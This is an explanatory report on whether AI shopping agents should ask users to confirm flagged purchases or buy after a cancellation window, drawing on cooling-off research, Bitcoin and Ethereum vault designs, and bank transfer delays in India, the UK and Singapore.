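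An Australian experiment tried to distinguish buyers who were happy with their choice from those who just didn't act. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, describes an online survey of 759 people that he ran with Josh Newton at Deakin University. Some participants could get in touch to reverse their first choice, as in a cooling-off period, while others had to get in touch to confirm it. Nobody in either group got in touch. When the researchers contacted participants and asked them to choose, 30% switched to the alternative, according to Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016). So the first group's silence can't have meant that everyone was happy.

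The Law Centre commissioned the research while campaigning for stronger protection than cooling-off periods provide. The result of exactly zero is also suspicious, because one in five eligible Victorians had cancelled something, and it may reflect how little people care about a choice in an online survey. The 30% result is more useful because it shows that asking people directly can reveal objections they don't act on by cancelling.

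Harrison and Sovern think that people become attached to what they have bought. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a candy bar, and about nine in ten declined to swap. In another, just holding a coupon for one option made people prefer it. So people can become attached to an item they didn't choose or haven't yet received, and the espresso buyer might feel attached as soon as they read a notice about "your new machine". Describing the purchase as a proposal might reduce the effect, although these experiments didn't test that.

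Another of Sovern's explanations is that people resist evidence that their own decisions were wrong. This should matter less when an agent made the choice. Some practical obstacles should matter less too, because a user who taps "cancel" in an agent's notice doesn't have to speak to anybody. In the first 1981 survey, 27% of the dissatisfied buyers who took no action said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson, and 19% said it was too much trouble, though these percentages come from fewer than 30 people. In Victoria, 85% of people who cancelled had to deal with the seller. One dating agency there said that about three clients a month tried to cancel and that it persuaded most of them not to.

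That leaves inertia. A user who does nothing avoids the purchase under a confirmation prompt but goes through with it under a cancellation window. Harrison proposes using inertia to protect buyers in doorstep sales by letting the contract lapse unless the buyer contacts the seller to confirm it a day or two after signing. *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* explains that the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, has recommended a similar opt-in rule for unsolicited sales. In the ACCC's survey, about 40% of people who had bought something through an unsolicited sale in the past two years had regretted it.

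When regret is that common, treating no reply as a refusal is an easy choice. The choice is harder for the espresso buyer, who asked for a machine and whose flagged purchases are mostly good.

### Does a window escape fatigue?

A delay-and-cancel window spares the user from having to approve each purchase, but the user still has to read the notice to stop a bad one. Among Anthropic's testers, attention to prompts fell from 17% to 5%. If attention to notices fell as steeply, a user who at first cancelled 48% of bad purchases would end up cancelling about 14%, and the agent would buy the rest.

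Someone tired of prompts may tap "approve" without reading, and the agent then buys the wrong machine, just as it would if they hadn't opened a cancellation notice. The prompt protects them only if they are so tired of messages that they stop answering, because the agent can't buy without approval.

Users can also turn off confirmation prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A shopper who told an agent to stop asking would likewise lose the protection of the prompt. A cancellation window is easier to disable by accident, because a shopper who muted the shopping app's notifications would miss the notices while the agent kept buying.

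Yan's results offer little support for the idea that sending fewer messages restores people's attention. In a second group, a language model approved the safe actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 46% of the extra actions, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each kind of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 chose "ask". When the agent then asked, they approved the lounge pass and the travel insurance 61% of the time.

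Yan treats the comparison with the third group as exploratory, because those participants saw a prompt only where they had chosen to. In such a short session, 18 prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Still, those who chose "ask" wanted a say in each decision, like the airline pilots who preferred to give explicit consent, and most of them agreed when prompted.

There is some evidence that people can supervise an agent by interrupting it. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work on its own more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a report on another Anthropic study. This is close to how a delay-and-cancel window should work, with purchases going through unless the user steps in. However, a programmer who interrupts is usually in the middle of a session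 with the agent, while a shopper may be asleep when the notice arrives.

### Reading the notice calmly

The best defense of the delay window is that people can read the notice when it suits them. A coding agent's approval prompt blocks a task midway, so approving is the quickest way to get back to work. If a purchase can be cancelled until tomorrow evening, the buyer can wait until after dinner to read the notice.

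Lawmakers have long used a related tool, the mandatory waiting period, which *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes as separating choice from action so that people have time to back out. In one case from the Consumer Affairs Victoria report, a woman whose employer had just cut her hours agreed over the phone to pay $3,300 towards a horse-racing tips service. She became anxious overnight and tried to cancel the next day. A night to think was enough to change her mind, but the company refused to release her, and she got her money back only after the agency stepped in.

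Of the people in Victoria who cancelled a phone or doorstep purchase, a little over a quarter did so within a day and almost half within three days. Many of the others waited until just before the deadline. A 24-hour window wouldn't necessarily miss everyone who took longer, because some of them would presumably have cancelled sooner if they had needed to.

The espresso buyer has less need to cool off, though, because they haven't just heard a sales pitch. For them the benefit is mainly convenience, which a prompt can offer too. If the agent asks for approval and leaves the request open until six tomorrow evening, the user can read it just as calmly after dinner. Giving people time to read calmly is a reason for a long window under either design, but it doesn't help decide what should happen if the user never replies.

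Extra time to cancel can also make people less careful at the start. Sovern cites research suggesting that buyers overestimate how likely they are to use a right to cancel later. A dating agency in Victoria said that the cooling-off period helped clients commit. A user who expects to catch mistakes during the window might similarly give the agent a higher spending limit and then not check its purchases.

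### How to compare the two designs directly

Of these studies, the Deakin experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, but its participants either heard nothing or had to answer a question. A delay-and-cancel window falls in between, since the user gets a message but doesn't have to respond. Yan's study used realistic agent tasks but had no cancellation window.

A fair test would give two groups of shoppers the same agent, flagged purchases, message and deadline, and vary only whether the agent buys if the shopper hasn't responded by the deadline. A third group could get an ordinary prompt that demands an immediate answer, which would show how much of any benefit comes from the extra time.

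The researchers would need to plant some bad purchases, some from fraudulent shops and some honest mistakes such as the too-tall machine, and stop those orders before any money moved. Participants should spend their own money on things they want, because either design could look useless if they don't care what is bought. The test should also run for months so that fatigue has time to set in, with some people getting one message a week and others several a day.

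In the cost model's example, a prompt stops 60% of bad purchases and a window stops 48%. An experiment would need about 270 people in each group, each facing one planted bad purchase, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to count the good purchases that each design loses.

For each bad purchase that went through, the app's records could show whether the user opened the notice, and a short interview could establish whether those who opened it spotted the problem. If most people never opened the notice, the designer should change when and how it arrives. If they read it and saw nothing wrong, it needs better information about the shop or the product. If they knew the agent had made a mistake and still didn't cancel, a clearer notice probably wouldn't have helped, but a confirmation prompt might have.

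## How do cryptocurrency vaults enforce a delay?

If a notice gives six tomorrow evening as the deadline for canceling a purchase, the user has to trust the agent's software to wait that long. A cryptocurrency vault stores coins so that the payment network enforces the wait, and even a thief with the owner's key can't shorten it. Vault designers assume that somebody is trying to steal the money, so their work shows what a delay-and-cancel window needs to withstand an attacker.

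### Why the wait comes before the payment

Bitcoin transactions are recorded on a public ledger called the blockchain. A network of computers adds them in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. To spend coins, the owner signs a transaction with a private key, which is a long secret number. The network checks the signature but not who made it, so anyone who learns the key can move the funds "instantly, anonymously, and irrevocably", as Möser, Eyal and Sirer wrote in *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016). There is no card issuer to reverse the payment.

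Victims rarely get stolen coins back. The security firm Blockaid studied 60 attacks in which thieves took $1.18 billion, and victims recovered only 0.8% of it, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026). The thieves moved the money in a median of 17 minutes.

Blockchain operators very occasionally reverse completed transactions. In August 2026, the operators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, discarded 11,000 blocks to undo a $74 million theft, erasing nearly two hours of everyone's transactions (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't have done the same. On those networks, a delay is useful only if it comes before the coins leave the owner's control.

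### A Bitcoin vault, step by step

Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016), a plain-language account of the design in *Bitcoin Covenants*, uses the example of a 24-hour delay. The owner has a spending key and a recovery key, and the vault works like this:

1. The owner deposits coins at a vault address. From then on, the only thing anyone can do with them is start a withdrawal, which requires the spending key.
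2. Someone signs with the spending key. The coins move to a holding address, where anyone reading the blockchain can see them, and the timer starts.
3. For 24 hours, nobody can take the coins out with the spending key, but the owner can use the recovery key to redirect them immediately.
4. If nobody uses the recovery key, the coins can go to the owner's ordinary wallet after 24 hours.

The owner needs the spending key regularly, so it may be on a phone or laptop that a thief can break into. They almost never need the recovery key, so it can stay offline in a safe. A thief who copies only the spending key can start the timer, but the owner then has a day to notice and redirect the coins. As with a delayed purchase, the transfer goes through unless the owner stops it, so the thief gets the coins if the owner doesn't notice.

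The delay applies only when coins move from the vault to the owner's ordinary wallet. The owner then pays shops from that wallet, and those payments are as final as any other cryptocurrency payment, so the owner can't cancel a purchase and take the coins back.

Möser and colleagues used a delay of 100 blocks, or about 17 hours. In their design, a recovery sends the coins into another 100-block wait, so if a thief steals both keys, the thief and the owner can keep redirecting the coins and neither ever gets to spend them. Hacking Distributed adds that the recovery key can destroy the coins to end the standoff. The owner still loses the coins, but vaults should be less attractive to steal from because the thief gains nothing. Möser and colleagues accept that a thief could still try blackmail, though contacting the victim would give the police a lead.

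### From covenants to BIP 443

Bitcoin can't use this design today. Its rules can restrict who spends a coin and when, but not where the coin goes next, so a thief with the spending key could skip the holding address. A rule that restricts the next transaction is called a covenant. Möser and colleagues wrote one as an addition to the standard Bitcoin software, but the network never adopted it.

One workaround needs no new rules. The owner creates a temporary key and uses it to sign two transactions in advance, one that starts a delayed withdrawal and one that sends the coins to safety. The owner then deletes the key and deposits the coins at its address. Nobody can sign any other transaction after that, so the coins can move only as the signed transactions allow.

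*BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023) lists the drawbacks of these pre-signed vaults. The owner has to fix the amounts in advance and keep the signed transactions while the coins are in the vault. Anyone who deposits to the same address twice loses coins. *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, by Lillian Wang, adds that the network can't check whether the owner deleted the key.

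BIP 345 was a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, a formal suggestion for changing the network's rules. It proposed an instruction called OP_VAULT that would let owners choose the destination when they start a withdrawal, and take out part of the money while leaving the rest in the vault. Until the withdrawal is final, the owner can send the coins along a recovery path to an address fixed when the vault was set up. The design can use three keys:

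| Key | Where the owner might keep it | What a thief with only this key can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending key | On the device they normally use | Start a withdrawal, which the owner can redirect during the delay |
| Recovery authorisation key (optional) | On paper, with several copies | Send the coins to the owner's own recovery address |
| Key to the recovery address | Locked away, or split among several devices | In the typical set-up, take everything at once |

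The middle key is useful because a thief gains little by stealing it. O'Beirne and Sanders recommend writing it down and copying it, since an owner who loses both it and the spending key will probably lose the coins. They also describe a defence against armed robbery that works much like a bank's time-locked safe. If the withdrawal delay is a week and the recovery address has a longer lock, the owner can prove to a robber that nobody can reach the money today.

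BIP 345 is now closed. Its proposed replacement, *BIP 443* (Ingala, 2025), describes a more general instruction that can be used to build vaults, among other things. One participant in a developers' discussion, *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)*, thought this instruction offered almost all of OP_VAULT's features. But BIP 443 was still a draft on 24 August 2026, with several sections unfinished and no decision on how to activate it. According to Wang, pre-signed transactions remain the most practical way to build a vault under Bitcoin's current rules.

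### Somebody has to be watching

A vault protects coins only if an unauthorized withdrawal is detected before the delay ends. The owner can run monitoring software on a phone or use a service called a watchtower. The type of watchtower that requires the most trust has a list of all the owner's vaults and starts a recovery itself if coins move without advance notice from the owner, so it works even when the owner is asleep or on a flight. The type that requires the least trust gets only a rough filter for which coins to monitor. It alerts the owner to possible matches and leaves the recovery to them.

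The watchtower also needs the coins' destination address. Wang explains that in some designs the destination is not fixed until the timer ends, so a theft looks like an ordinary withdrawal until it is too late. With BIP 443, an owner could build a vault that requires anyone starting a withdrawal to name the destination up front. The watchtower could then compare it with a list of approved addresses.

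Wang's example of the threat is the July attack on Coldcard, a device for storing keys. The attackers reconstructed private keys and drained more than 5,200 addresses. A vault might have saved some of those coins, but only if the owner had created the recovery key on a different kind of device and had somebody watching the vault.

### Why Argent dropped its delay

Ethereum users can enforce a delay without waiting for a change in the network's rules by keeping funds in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that applies the conditions written into it. Argent, a phone wallet built this way, originally blocked transfers above a daily limit for 24 hours so that the owner could approve or cancel them. Wright's *Argent's 10 Security Secrets (& 2 bonus treats)* (now dated 2024) describes this older design.

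According to Lesuisse (2021, *Argent*), Argent had replaced the delay with approvals by May 2021. Owners could send money with one tap to an address they trusted. Any other transfer needed approval from a "guardian", which could be a friend, a second device or Argent's own two-factor check.

Lesuisse announced the change in *Argent Vault* (now dated 2025) and gave three reasons for it. To apply a limit in money terms, the wallet needed a price on the blockchain for every asset, and some assets didn't have one. Storing and updating the limit also made up a large part of Argent's network fees. Finally, because fees had risen, people were making fewer transfers, mostly to a handful of addresses, so a trusted list covered most of them. These reasons have little to do with whether the delay stopped thieves, but the last might apply to shopping as well, since many people buy mainly from a few shops.

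Argent kept its delays for changes to the rules and lengthened some of them. The wait to trust a new address, for example, rose from 24 hours to 36. A thief who wanted to avoid the guardians would have to add an address first, which would give the owner a day and a half to notice. Owners rarely add addresses, so the wait is only a minor inconvenience. Loopring, another Ethereum wallet, similarly delays increases to its spending limit by 24 hours but applies decreases immediately, according to its documentation.

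Other wallets also require approval rather than impose a delay when a payment exceeds a limit. Bitkey's *What happens if I exceed my daily transfer limit* says the owner must approve such a payment on a separate device. MetaMask's wallet for AI agents requires two-factor approval if a transaction would push spending over a 24-hour limit, according to its *Outflow policy*.

### Delays on shared funds

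Many cryptocurrency platforms hold money for thousands of people and let a committee or a vote of token holders change how the platform works. A time-lock delays an approved change so that users can object or withdraw their money before it takes effect.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, removed its time-locks a few days before a theft on 1 April 2026. It had also started allowing two of its five Security Council members to approve a change. The attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign malicious changes in advance, according to BlockSec (2026), and used a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. Once they had control, they made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes and took an estimated $285 million. Halborn's *Explained the Drift Hack April 2026* (2026) points out that a time-lock would have given the Council a chance to detect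 and reverse the changes, which the approval requirement alone did not prevent.

Radar Digital reported in *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol* (2026) that a 24-hour delay blocked seven suspicious withdrawals and preserved 66,134 XUSD tokens after attacks on Sovryn, a finance platform on the Rootstock network. Other funds had already left the platform, and Sovryn suspended operations.

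The same kind of delay can hold up a repair. In September 2021, an upgrade to Compound, a lending platform on Ethereum, introduced a bug that paid some users far too many of its COMP tokens. About 280,000 tokens, worth roughly $80 million, were at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days. Two of those days were for the time-lock, and the rest were for review and voting. During the wait, somebody called a public function that sent the faulty contract about 202,000 more tokens, worth more than $60 million.

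A rule like Loopring's might have helped. Stopping payments tightens the rules, so it could have taken effect immediately while the corrected code waited the full week. But someone has to hold the power to stop payments, and that person could misuse it.

The exchange Coinbase introduced vaults in 2014 that held each withdrawal for 48 hours so that the customer could cancel it. A delay could also protect the exchange itself from theft. On 29 October 2026, 18,270 bitcoins left a Binance wallet after attackers reached the systems that sign its withdrawals. Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, tested a prototype that first sends large batches of withdrawals to a holding address. The payout then has to wait for a set number of blocks, during which a separate recovery key can send the coins to offline storage.

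On a private test network, direct payments took one block to confirm, and payments with a six-block delay took seven. On Bitcoin, seven blocks would take about 70 minutes. Batches below the threshold aren't delayed, so an attacker could avoid the wait by keeping each batch small, although the prototype also limits total spending. Cui and colleagues don't claim their design would have stopped the Binance theft, because the exchange hasn't disclosed enough about its signing systems.

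### When somebody else cancels

An attacker can also gain the power to cancel. According to *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), a thief who copies a pre-signed vault's stored transactions can't keep the coins but can force the owner into the recovery process. BIP 345 also allowed vaults without an authorisation key, where anyone who knew the details of the recovery path could start a recovery. The owner would still own the coins but would then have to retrieve a key they had deliberately made hard to reach.

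Requiring a key for recovery prevents strangers from starting one, but it also prevents an owner who has lost the key from doing so. *The Cost of Custody* (2026), a Virginia Tech study of four vault designs, found that none had both a recovery that anyone could start and protection against hostile recoveries.

Argent's wallet lets an owner who has lost their phone regain access through a recovery, which puts a new key in control. In 2020, a recovery needed approval from half of the wallet's guardians, rounded up, and took effect after 36 hours unless the owner cancelled it. A wallet with no guardians needed no approvals, so a stranger could start a recovery and take over the wallet if the owner did nothing. The security firm OpenZeppelin discovered the flaw, and its *Argent vulnerability report* (2020) counted 329 wallets at immediate risk.

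Argent's system would have alerted the owner by text message and email, but cancelling once wasn't enough. The attacker could start another recovery straight away, and the wallet was locked during each attempt, so the owner might never be able to move the money. The owner could prevent this by adding a guardian between attempts. Argent began contacting users after OpenZeppelin reported the flaw, but three days after the report only 13 of the 329 wallets had a guardian. Many owners had little reason to respond, since only 74 of the wallets held any funds.

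A thief may also be able to cancel the owner's attempt to recover a wallet. Argent warns on its support pages that if a wallet has just one guardian, a thief who has stolen the owner's key can cancel a recovery with that key alone. With two guardians, the thief would need one of them to agree. Cancelling should require a different credential from spending, and the spending credential shouldn't be able to undo the cancellation.

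Network fees are another obstacle, because every Bitcoin transaction carries one, including a recovery. A contributor to *OP_VAULT comments*, another developers' discussion, imagined a thief who has the spending key and fills a block with small withdrawals from the vault. If recovering the coins costs more than they are worth, the owner may abandon them. *The Cost of Custody* measured how many of these withdrawals an attacker could create in one block, and found 3,427 for OP_VAULT and 6,172 for BIP 443. Recovering many withdrawals in one transaction makes the attack less effective but doesn't rule it out.

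### What carries over to purchases

An agent that doesn't pay until its window closes shares the most important feature of a vault, which is that the money is still in the user's account when they cancel. Unlike a vault, it doesn't need a recovery address, and cancelling is free. A hostile cancellation is also usually less serious, except when it stops something like a repeat order of medicine.

The automated watcher is harder to copy. A watchtower can check whether the owner approved the destination in advance and treat anything else as theft. The espresso purchase was flagged because the user had never bought from that shop, yet most such purchases are fine. Cancelling all of them would have the same result as never buying, which is the most expensive option in the cost model's example. If a watcher could raise the share of bad purchases cancelled in time from 48% to 95% without stopping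 more good ones, the cost of waiting would fall from $4.40 to about $1.58. But it would have to evaluate shops and products, which a watchtower never does.

A vault also does little to protect owners from their bad decisions. Suppose a fraudster persuades someone to withdraw their savings for a fake investment. The owner starts the withdrawal with the right key and tells the watchtower to expect it, so no alarm goes off. They have 24 hours to change their mind and cancel with the recovery key. If they don't, they send the coins to the fraudster the next day, and the payment is final.

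An agent that chooses the wrong espresso machine is more like this owner than a thief, because the user gave it permission to spend. A check for stolen keys would find nothing wrong, even if the shop is fraudulent or the machine is too tall for the shelf.

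## What happened when banks and regulators delayed transfers?

A vault's delay can defeat a thief who has copied a key, but it does little when a fraudster persuades the owner to pay. Banks have the same problem with authorised push payments, which are transfers that account holders order themselves, even if they were deceived into it. Passwords and security codes don't stop these frauds because the victim enters them willingly. Several countries have turned to delays instead. India considered a national delay-and-cancel window in April 2026, but by November it had moved to a scheme in which payments stop unless confirmed.

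### India's proposed one-hour lag

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), described a delay window in a discussion paper, *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). If somebody sent ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more to a person, a sole trader or a partnership, their bank would wait an hour before completing the transfer.

The bank would provisionally debit the payer's account, and the payer could cancel for any reason within the hour. If they did nothing, the transfer would go through. When a transfer looked unusual, the bank could also explain its suspicion and ask the payer to reconfirm, which would put a confirmation prompt inside the window. RBI didn't say what should happen if the payer ignored that request.

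This window would open just after the person had acted, as Gmail's Undo Send does, so an hour may be plenty. But an hour could be far too short for the espresso buyer, who would depend on a notice.

RBI had good reason to look for new protections against fraud. Reports of digital payment fraud in India rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025. The sums involved rose from about ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion, though they barely grew in 2025. According to RBI, criminals now rarely take over accounts and usually persuade the owner to pay instead.

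The ₹10,000 threshold would exempt small payments, which account for little of the money lost to fraud. Transactions above it make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value. If those shares held in 2025, the average loss was about ₹179,000 above the threshold and ₹2,200 below it. A fraudster could avoid the rule by asking for smaller payments, but collecting ₹179,000 would take at least 18 of them, which would give the victim more chances to become suspicious.

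RBI proposed to exempt all payments to merchants, along with recurring payments and cheques. It reasoned that banks and payment companies vet merchants before letting them take payments, and that payment networks typically offer chargebacks, whereas transfers between bank accounts have no comparable safeguard. The espresso buyer would therefore get no delay if the agent paid by card, even at a shop the buyer had never used. The delay might apply if the shop insisted on a transfer to a personal account, which would itself be suspicious.

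The paper also listed drawbacks. Banks would have to build systems for queuing and cancelling transfers, and the delay would undermine the main attraction of instant payments. Customers might not understand why some payments waited and others didn't.

RBI asked the public whether every large transfer should wait, or only those that the payer's bank considers risky. To apply the cost model, suppose that an hour's wait costs an honest payer ₹10 in inconvenience, and that one victim in ten uses the hour to cancel. With an average loss of ₹179,000, the delay saves more than it costs only if at least one delayed transfer in about 1,800 is fraudulent. RBI's figures cover frauds but not honest transfers, so they don't show whether the rate is that high. It probably is among transfers that a bank has some reason to doubt.

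### Why a scammer might outwait the delay

RBI's main argument for the lag was that it counters the urgency and psychological pressure fraudsters use to keep victims from stopping to think. Fraudsters may pretend to be a relative or invent a medical or legal emergency. If the money can't leave for an hour, the fraudster has to keep up the deception for that long, and the victim has time to phone the relative.

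Some fraudsters can easily wait out a one-hour delay. In a "digital arrest", criminals posing as police tell the victim that they are under investigation and keep them on a video call. Indians reportedly filed more than 21,900 complaints about this scam between January and August 2026, involving over ₹6.47 billion, or nearly ₹300,000 per complaint, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). The criminal can keep watching the victim until the hour is up, and the victim may be too afraid to cancel the payment.

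Other victims are under no pressure because they think they have made a good investment. The average investment scam may take as long as 18 months to report, based on 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, cites the figure. It also found that, for scams in the last nine months of 2023, victims reported only about 80% of the eventual total by value within six months. A delay can't help these people unless something changes their minds during it, such as a call from the bank.

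RBI also suggested letting payers bypass the lag for urgent payments. A payer could whitelist a single transfer, or whitelist the recipient so that all later payments to that recipient would skip the lag. RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might talk victims into doing this. Whitelisting one transfer amounts to answering a confirmation prompt, so a coached victim would presumably approve it. Whitelisting the recipient is worse, because the fraudster could then ask for more payments that would go through immediately.

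Argent, the cryptocurrency wallet, dealt with this by making owners wait 36 hours before it trusted a new address. RBI proposed a similar delay elsewhere in the same paper. It wanted older and disabled customers to nominate a trusted person to approve their large transfers, and to wait 24 hours before they could replace that person or leave the scheme. It proposed no such wait for whitelisting a recipient. Adding one would have closed much of the gap, since few people need to whitelist someone permanently within the hour. It wouldn't have worked for single urgent transfers, because customers whitelist those to avoid waiting.

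An AI shopping agent could have the same weakness if its notice includes a button marked "always trust this shop". A user who taps it to speed up one order would remove the check from every later order from that shop.

### Silence comes to mean no

On 23 November 2026, RBI published draft rules that left out the one-hour delay, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The draft kept the proposal to have a trusted person approve transfers. In April, RBI had suggested making this mandatory for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities. The draft makes it voluntary and open to every customer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026).

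The customer chooses the amount above which a transfer needs the trusted person's approval. When the customer orders such a transfer, the bank tells the trusted person the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the customer wrote. The trusted person then has an hour to consent. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) quotes the rule that the bank must reject the transfer if the trusted person refuses or doesn't respond. The trusted person can't use the account and isn't liable for what happens in it.

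RBI's April paper included a one-hour lag, after which a payment would go through unless the payer cancelled it. Under the November draft, a payment would be stopped unless a trusted person approved it within an hour. The April paper had presented both ideas as separate options, and RBI carried only the second forward. It would apply only to customers who sign up, so other customers' large transfers could still go through at once, with no delay during which to cancel.

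RBI said it wanted to give customers greater control over how, and how much, they use digital payments. That aim fits voluntary tools better than a compulsory delay, but it doesn't specifically explain why RBI dropped the delay. The drawbacks it had listed in April and the public's comments on the paper may have contributed to the decision.

The cost model partly supports the new default. Large transfers have a high *L*, and a failed one often has a low *M* because the customer can phone the trusted person and try again, so a prompt is favoured. But genuine transfers will fail fairly often if trusted people are slow to answer. If they replied at the pace that Scerri and colleagues found for handheld devices, 37% would miss the deadline. When awake, someone who has agreed to help a parent with their banking would probably reply faster than a researcher answering a question about a meeting.

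RBI recognised that an unavailable trusted person could hold up a payment. It also noted that the arrangement oddly gives someone with no legal stake in an account power over the money leaving it. Ireland avoids this by letting banks phone a customer's trusted contact, who can offer support but has no say in the decision. This limits the harm an untrustworthy contact can do, but it also means the contact can't stop a victim who insists on paying.

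The Indian draft has gaps too. Like the April proposal, it excludes merchant payments and recurring payments, and it now also excludes all payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment system. A fraudster who learned that a victim had a trusted person might ask for a UPI payment instead. The arrangement is also voluntary, so people who are confident they would never fall for a scam won't sign up.

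The draft's other tools don't require anyone to respond at the time. Customers could cap their daily spending or switch off a payment channel for certain hours. Switching payments off overnight would help against a thief who times an order so that its cancellation window runs while the user is asleep. A "stop switch" would block all new payments that the customer starts, but not recurring payments already in place, so an agent's purchases might continue if the user had set up a recurring payment for it.

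If RBI adopts the draft, most of it will take effect on 1 July 2027. Mithun MK reported in *RBI draft* that a wider definition of bank negligence would apply from 1 January. According to Business Standard, the definition covers banks that fail to send a mandatory transaction alert or to apply a limit the customer has set. A similar rule for shopping agents would make the company behind the agent responsible when a notice never arrives.

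### Holds in the UK and cooling-off periods in Singapore

In the UK, a bank must normally deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to take up to 72 hours longer, for a total of four business days. According to RBI's review of foreign rules, the money stays in the payer's account while the bank investigates, which can include contacting the recipient's bank or the police.

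The bank must tell the customer about the delay and give the reason. It is also liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes, so it has a financial reason not to hold payments carelessly. The company that sets the length of an agent's cancellation window usually lacks that incentive, because it loses nothing when the user waits an extra day for a purchase.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, has told banks that a payment isn't suspicious just because it's unusual. By that standard, a first order from an unfamiliar shop wouldn't justify a delay. Most flagged purchases are unusual in this way, so a shopping agent that followed the British rule would delay very few of them. It would have to check the rest another way or let them through.

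Payment initiation firms, which start bank transfers from inside a shop's website or app, complain that they can't cancel a payment order once the bank has delayed it. Suppose the agent pays for the espresso machine this way, the bank delays the payment, and the agent buys the same machine elsewhere. If the bank later releases the first payment, the user may end up with two machines. An agent should therefore assume that a delayed payment could still go through until the bank confirms that it has refused it.

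Singapore mostly delays payments after events that often precede theft. According to the RBI, banks there must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or makes a first transfer to a new recipient. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit payments from the account. This resembles Argent's delays on rule changes. It works better against thieves who have stolen login details than against fraudsters who have won the victim's trust, although the wait for new recipients could slow both.

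Swedish banks announced a package in May 2024 that included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new recipients and limits on unusually large transfers. The bankers' association left the details to each bank. That alone would make it hard to judge the effect of delays from national fraud figures.

| Rule | What starts the wait | Length | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, April 2026 proposal | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more | One hour | The transfer goes through |
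| India, November 2026 draft | A transfer above the customer's chosen limit, if they have a trusted person | Up to one hour | The bank rejects the transfer |
| UK | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to four business days in all | The bank decides |
| Singapore | A new device, reset login details or a new recipient | At least 12 hours | The restrictions end |

### Fraud fell in the UK, but delays weren't the only change

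In the same month that UK banks gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer, a much bigger change required them to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each had to pay half.

Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams over the UK's main instant payment system then averaged about 21% less than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less sharply, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

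Frontier Economics concluded that the refund rule was an important cause of the fall, partly because the banks with the highest fraud rates improved the most. That is plausible, because many of those banks had rarely refunded victims before and now had a strong reason to prevent scams. But unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Because the rule applied to every bank at once, Frontier Economics had no unaffected banks for comparison, and it said it couldn't be definitive about the size of the effect.

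The fall is even weaker evidence about the effect of delays. Banks mentioned them as one of many controls, well behind better transaction monitoring. Some had delayed payments into or out of suspicious accounts. RBI had preferred to put its lag at the payer's end because that was easier to implement, but a delay at the receiving end has an advantage when a fraudster is coaching the victim. The victim can't use a whitelist to bypass it, and the fraudster has to explain to a bank where the money came from.

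Banks recover little of the money once it disappears, so catching it beforehand matters. Under the refund rule, sending banks recovered 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund, and they recovered at least some of the money in 28% of cases.

In the riskiest cases, several banks had specialist staff speak to the customer to interrupt the scam and help them reconsider, rather than relying on a delay to change their mind. The banks called this "breaking the spell". This evidence comes from interviews with the banks, so it doesn't show how often the conversations worked.

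Refund decisions also don't show how many victims carried on after a warning. Banks can refuse to refund a customer who was too careless, for example by disregarding a relevant warning, and they rejected 3% of claims for carelessness. But one firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for this reason while others rejected none, so the differences probably reflect the banks' policies more than their customers' behaviour.

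These controls made some payments less convenient, mainly riskier ones such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that people used instant payments less as a result. One provider's data suggested that extra approval screens might lead some customers to abandon a payment, though the overall share who completed their payments stayed broadly stable.

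Some fraud may also have moved to where the refund rule didn't apply. Reported losses from international transfer scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, a little over half the £73 million fall. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts scams by when the bank recorded them and the other by when they happened. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, but they were already growing before the rule. Similarly, if a shopping agent delays card payments but not gift cards or bank transfers, a fraudulent shop will ask for one of those instead.

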